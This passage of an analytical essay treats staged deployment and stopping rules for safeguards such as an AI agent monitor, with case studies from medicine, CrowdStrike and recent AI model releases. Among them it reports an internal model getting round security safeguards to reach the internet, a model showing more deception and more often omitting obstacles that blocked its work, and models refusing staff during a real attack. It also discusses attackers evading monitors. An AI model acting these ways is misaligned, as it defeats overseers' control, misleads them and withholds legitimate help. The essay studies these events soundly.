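Stages of this length provide little evidence about the worst losses. The company's engineers estimate that the chance of permanently losing the customer database is about 1% a month. In a three-month trial on a tenth of the teams, the chance of such a loss would be only 0.3% without any monitor, so a trial without one is almost no evidence that the monitor prevents it. Even 24 months of full use without a loss would be weak evidence, since that would happen 79% of the time with no monitor.

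The company can learn more by deliberately causing failures in controlled tests. It can instruct agents to wipe a copy of the database, cut the monitor's power halfway through a transfer, and test whether the backup can be restored. It can also limit how much any one failure could destroy before it moves to the next stage.

Unlike other sources of harm, adversaries respond to the safeguard. During shadow running they have no reason to evade a monitor that blocks nothing, and in a small trial they can attack the teams without it. The detection rate may therefore fall as the company comes to rely on the monitor. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful actions each month come from attackers who learn to get 90% of theirs past the monitor. The overall detection rate would drop only from 80% to 73%, which the company might attribute to chance, but the missed actions could be the most damaging ones. The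 company should measure deliberate attacks separately and regularly pay outsiders to attempt new ones, as Anthropic did with Apollo Research during its own rollout.

### Stopping rules that work in both directions

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will trigger withdrawal or wider use. Medical researchers have long used both kinds. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, and the organisers stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989. In 1986 researchers had stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT and offered the drug to all the patients, because only one of 145 on AZT had died, compared with 19 of 137 on the placebo.

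Without rules for withdrawing a safeguard or widening its use, a company may keep a failing one because nobody wants to admit the mistake, or study a good one indefinitely while the harm continues. A deadline is the simplest way to prevent endless study. The company calculated that a study lasting more than about six and a half months is worse than deploying the monitor for good, so it could set the deadline a little before that. If the deadline passed without a decision, the company would deploy the monitor unless a named manager gave written reasons for waiting.

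The rule for withdrawing the monitor should allow for chance variation in test results. The monitor is worthwhile only if it catches at least 58% of harmful actions, and the company expects it to catch 80%. Suppose the company decides to withdraw the monitor if it catches fewer than 70% of planted cases. With 200 cases, the chance of wrongly withdrawing a monitor that catches 80% and the chance of keeping one that catches 58% are each below one in 1,000. With 50 cases, they are about 3% and 6%, respectively.

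Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If a company tests each month's figures separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. It can keep the yearly chance below 5% by setting the monthly chance at 0.4%. If the harm is severe and obvious, such as when a monitor is deleting records, staff should act at once and run the statistical tests later.

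People who gain from wider use should not be the only ones with the authority to stop a deployment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with that access could at least tell whether a company was following its own rules.

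### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small update meant to recognise a newly observed attack technique. A mistake in the update made Windows crash, and affected computers usually crashed again when they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many computers could not run long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

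CrowdStrike traced the crash to a rule that looked for a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20. An automatic check should have caught this but was also faulty, and earlier updates of the same type had worked. Customers could already stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but not on these smaller updates, which went to everyone at once.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have gone without protection against one new technique for an hour. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates. Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, so a company that considers a deployment reversible should test whether its off switch works when the system is down.

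### The cost of patching slowly

Waiting too long to install a fix can be just as harmful. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Most victims had not installed the fix.

The best length for a trial depends on how quickly each kind of harm appears. Suppose an update that fixes a security flaw on 10,000 computers has a one in 500 chance of crashing every computer it reaches, and each crash counts as one unit of harm. Sending the update to all of them at once causes an average of 20 units of harm, while trying it on 1% first causes 0.2. If an attack through the flaw would do 50,000 units of harm, the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack during the wait is below about 0.04%. If such attacks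 come once in 200 days on average, that chance is about 0.02% for an hour's wait and 3.4% for a week's, so the company should wait an hour but not a week.

AI makes both problems worse, because attackers find flaws sooner and defenders have more fixes to install. *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If one in 5,000 of those fixes had caused an outage, Anthropic would have had three or four outages.

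In November 2026 a string of outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, write that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other bad actors had caused them.

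The director of national intelligence linked the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI has found, the Associated Press reported. Officials did not link the other four cases to that rush, and one case out of five is weak evidence that hurried patching is a general problem. Judging whether the NSA patched too fast would also require knowing how many urgent fixes it installed without trouble and how many break-ins those fixes prevented.

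### Restricted release as partial deployment

A developer can also deploy a model partially, by limiting who can use it or which requests it will answer. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, came out only about two months after the April announcement, so Amodei was evidently using a different start or end date.

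The defenders gained time, but its value is uncertain. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A head start helps defenders most when it lets them find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Giving defenders this time meant that Anthropic gave up sales and organisations outside the programme had to wait. The selected users also had little reason to misuse the model, so their experience revealed little about how criminals would use it.

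Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A false alarm does less harm this way than if the request were refused outright. If a refusal does one unit of harm to a harmless user and a weaker answer does 0.2, the filter can raise five times as many false alarms for the same total harm. In Anthropic's replay, Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three of the break-ins it studied, but Anthropic's models also refused to help Hugging Face's staff during a real attack. The US government was not satisfied with the restriction and forced Anthropic to suspend the public release later in June.

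Google was more cautious with its most powerful model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being and gave it a limited release. Google could look for problems among fewer users, but it gave up some sales. The size of the benefit is unknown because it consists of misuse that did not happen.

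OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, approved of the decision to halt. He argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But all brakes sometimes fail, so the car should be compared with the one people would drive instead. Customers in this case still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement, so the halt is easier to defend than withholding a safeguard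 that has no substitute. Baronchelli also acknowledged that the public information did not show how likely the shelved model was to cause harm.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, though, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI therefore appears to have avoided a step backwards by delaying for about a month. But the model's system card also reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Fazl Barez of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix it.

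### Anthropic's delay

Press accounts of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November differ. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, Eadicicco describes a pause in releases, and Johnson runs the two together as a six-week delay to a release. The essay by Amodei treats them as separate decisions. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, long before anyone can use it. The essay also describes three other restrictions:

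- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The main purpose of Anthropic's training delay was to protect the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

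The plan had not changed by 3 December. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the same dates and adds that Anthropic's current models remain available. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic expects smaller experiments to recover some of the lost time. Lifland favours a much longer pause, and his estimate comes from a model with many uncertain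 assumptions. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from better security, which could be larger than the benefit from postponing capabilities because a company cannot recall stolen weights.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the paragraph about the delay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out without seeing the original schedule, which the embedded evaluators might be able to check.

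Lifland expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait, which in effect adds a stage between training a model and using it to build the next one. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Cornelißen reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI considers both waits too short.

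Anthropic's delays are incomplete as stopping rules. The training delay has an end date, but Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", without saying what result would satisfy the company. The pause in releases lasts until the filters improve, but Anthropic has stated no target or deadline. It could publish a minimum detection rate for the filters and the security tests that its systems must pass before training starts. Outsiders could then tell in January whether it had met its standards or lowered them.

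### The decision record

The company with the monitor can fit its whole decision on one page and sign it before shadow running begins.

| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Decision, 7 December 2026 | Run the monitor in shadow in January. From 1 February to 30 April, let it block actions for a tenth of teams, chosen at random. Keep all reviewers. |
| Baseline | The reviewers as they perform now, catching about 30% of serious incidents. Second baseline: narrower access for the agents, which the security team will test by 1 March. |
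| Estimates | 100 harmful actions per million (range 60 to 170). Monthly harm of 3,500 units with the reviewers and 2,400 with the monitor. |
| Break-even rate | 56 harmful actions per million. |
| Least certain figure | The monthly chance of an outage. The company assumes 2%, and the monitor loses its advantage at 7.5%. |
| Dissent | The head of operations puts the chance of an outage at 10% and would begin with systems where a block can do little damage. She would accept the wider trial if the monitor passed a week of deliberate failures on a copy of the live systems. |
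| Results that end deployment | The monitor catches fewer than 70% of 200 planted cases, costly false alarms exceed 210 a month in the trial, or staff cannot reverse an outage within an hour. |
| Results and dates that end withholding | If the monitor catches at least 70% of planted cases in January, the trial starts on 1 February without further approval. If the trial triggers none of the limits above, all teams get the monitor by 1 June unless the chief executive gives written reasons for waiting. |
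| Who can stop it | The head of security, alone and at any time. An outside auditor sees every result. |
| Review date | 3 May 2027, then every six months. |
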